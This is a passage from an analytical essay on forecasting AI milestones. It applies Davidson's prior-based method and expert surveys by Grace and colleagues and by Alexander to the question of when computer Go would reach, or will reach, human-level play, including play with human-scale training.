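Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. The chance of success reaches 50% after N − 1 trials, so a forecaster can choose N from the typical length of past projects. Davidson lists eleven successful scientific and technological efforts, with a median length of 75 years. Taken at face value, that median gives N = 76.

He prefers a lower first-trial probability, about 1/300, partly because a list of successes leaves out the efforts that failed. A value of 1/300 means a 25% chance of success within a century. He also looks at unsolved conjectures in mathematics, which suggest about 1/170, and at how rarely new technologies have transformed work and society, which suggests less than 1/130. He considers all these arguments fairly weak. If each calendar year from 1956 counts as a trial, 1/300 gives a 4% chance of success by 2036. His overall estimate, which also accounts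 for growing research effort and computing power, is 8%.

The 75-year median would have been a sensible guide in 1968. It gives a 39% chance of success within 48 years, so the time Go actually took was unremarkable. In 2014, however, it gives only a 1.6% chance within two years and 7.6% within ten, which is lower than Laplace's rule gives. Raising N corrects the early optimism, but the forecast still doesn't take account of the match results.

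Davidson acknowledges that his method excludes evidence of how close a goal is and how quickly people are approaching it. He thinks this makes his near-term forecasts too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were far from matching humans at everything. The same omission made the 2014 forecast for Go too low, because programs were already within four stones of veteran champions.

Defining trials by research work would have helped a forecaster who knew about DeepMind's plans, because the 30 to 40 person-years that went into AlphaGo would have counted for more than two ordinary years of computer Go.

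### What a twelfth case would change

Adding Go to Davidson's eleven efforts at 48 years would lower the median from 75 years to between 61.5 and 75, depending on how long the next-shortest effort took. The first-trial probability would rise from 1 in 76 to at most about 1 in 63. If Go is instead counted from the first Ing contest, it took 29 years, and the median could fall as far as 52. The choice of start date can therefore matter almost as much as whether to include Go.

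Go's place on such a list is also debatable. Davidson's category is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to develop, and computer Go, with its tiny teams, hardly fits.

Go alone leaves the yearly chance of success very uncertain. Someone who starts with Laplace's assumptions, then sees 47 years of failure and a success in the 48th, should be 90% sure that the yearly chance was between 0.7% and 9.3%. Goals at the two ends of that range take 137 years and 11 years on average. This range applies only to goals exactly as hard as Go, and for other goals a forecaster also has to judge whether they are easier or harder.

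### Go with a human's amount of practice

Researchers have also made forecasts for a harder version of the goal. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in May and June 2016, weeks after the Lee Sedol match, and asked 42 of them when AI would beat the best Go players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played".

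The question included estimates that Lee had played 50,000 games in his life and that AlphaGo had played a hundred million against itself. AlphaGo would have exceeded the limit even without self-play, because it also trained on 160,000 games between humans.

Later surveys repeated the question:

| Survey | Even odds by | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about 2034 | Grace and colleagues, average of fitted curves |
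| 2016 | mid-2024 | Alexander, median |
| 2022 | 2032 | Alexander, median |
| 2023 | 2033 at the latest | Grace and colleagues, average of fitted curves |

The two dates for 2016 are almost ten years apart, although they come from the same survey. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so a few people who expected a very long wait could shift the result much more than they could shift a median. Half the respondents also estimated the probability of success by given years, instead of naming the year when it would reach a given probability, and this tended to produce later forecasts.

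The limit for 2023 follows from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks, including Go, at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years.

By Alexander's figures, the expected date for the limited-practice goal became 7½ years later between 2016 and 2022, a larger delay than for any other task in the survey except winning the World Series of Poker. Respondents in 2016 expected success in about eight years, and those in 2022 expected it in ten. He suspects that many respondents choose a wait that sounds reasonable for a hard problem, whatever the year. The poker forecasts support his explanation, since the 2022 respondents expected success in 2027, although he and the other judges thought a program had already met that goal in 2019. The Go dates are therefore weak evidence of when a program will learn from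 so few games.

Alexander counted the Go goal as unmet in 2023, but that judgment is three years old and doesn't settle whether AI could meet the goal now. Respondents to the 2022 and 2023 surveys also estimated only when a well-funded laboratory could meet it within a year if it chose to, which might be long before anyone decides to build such a program.
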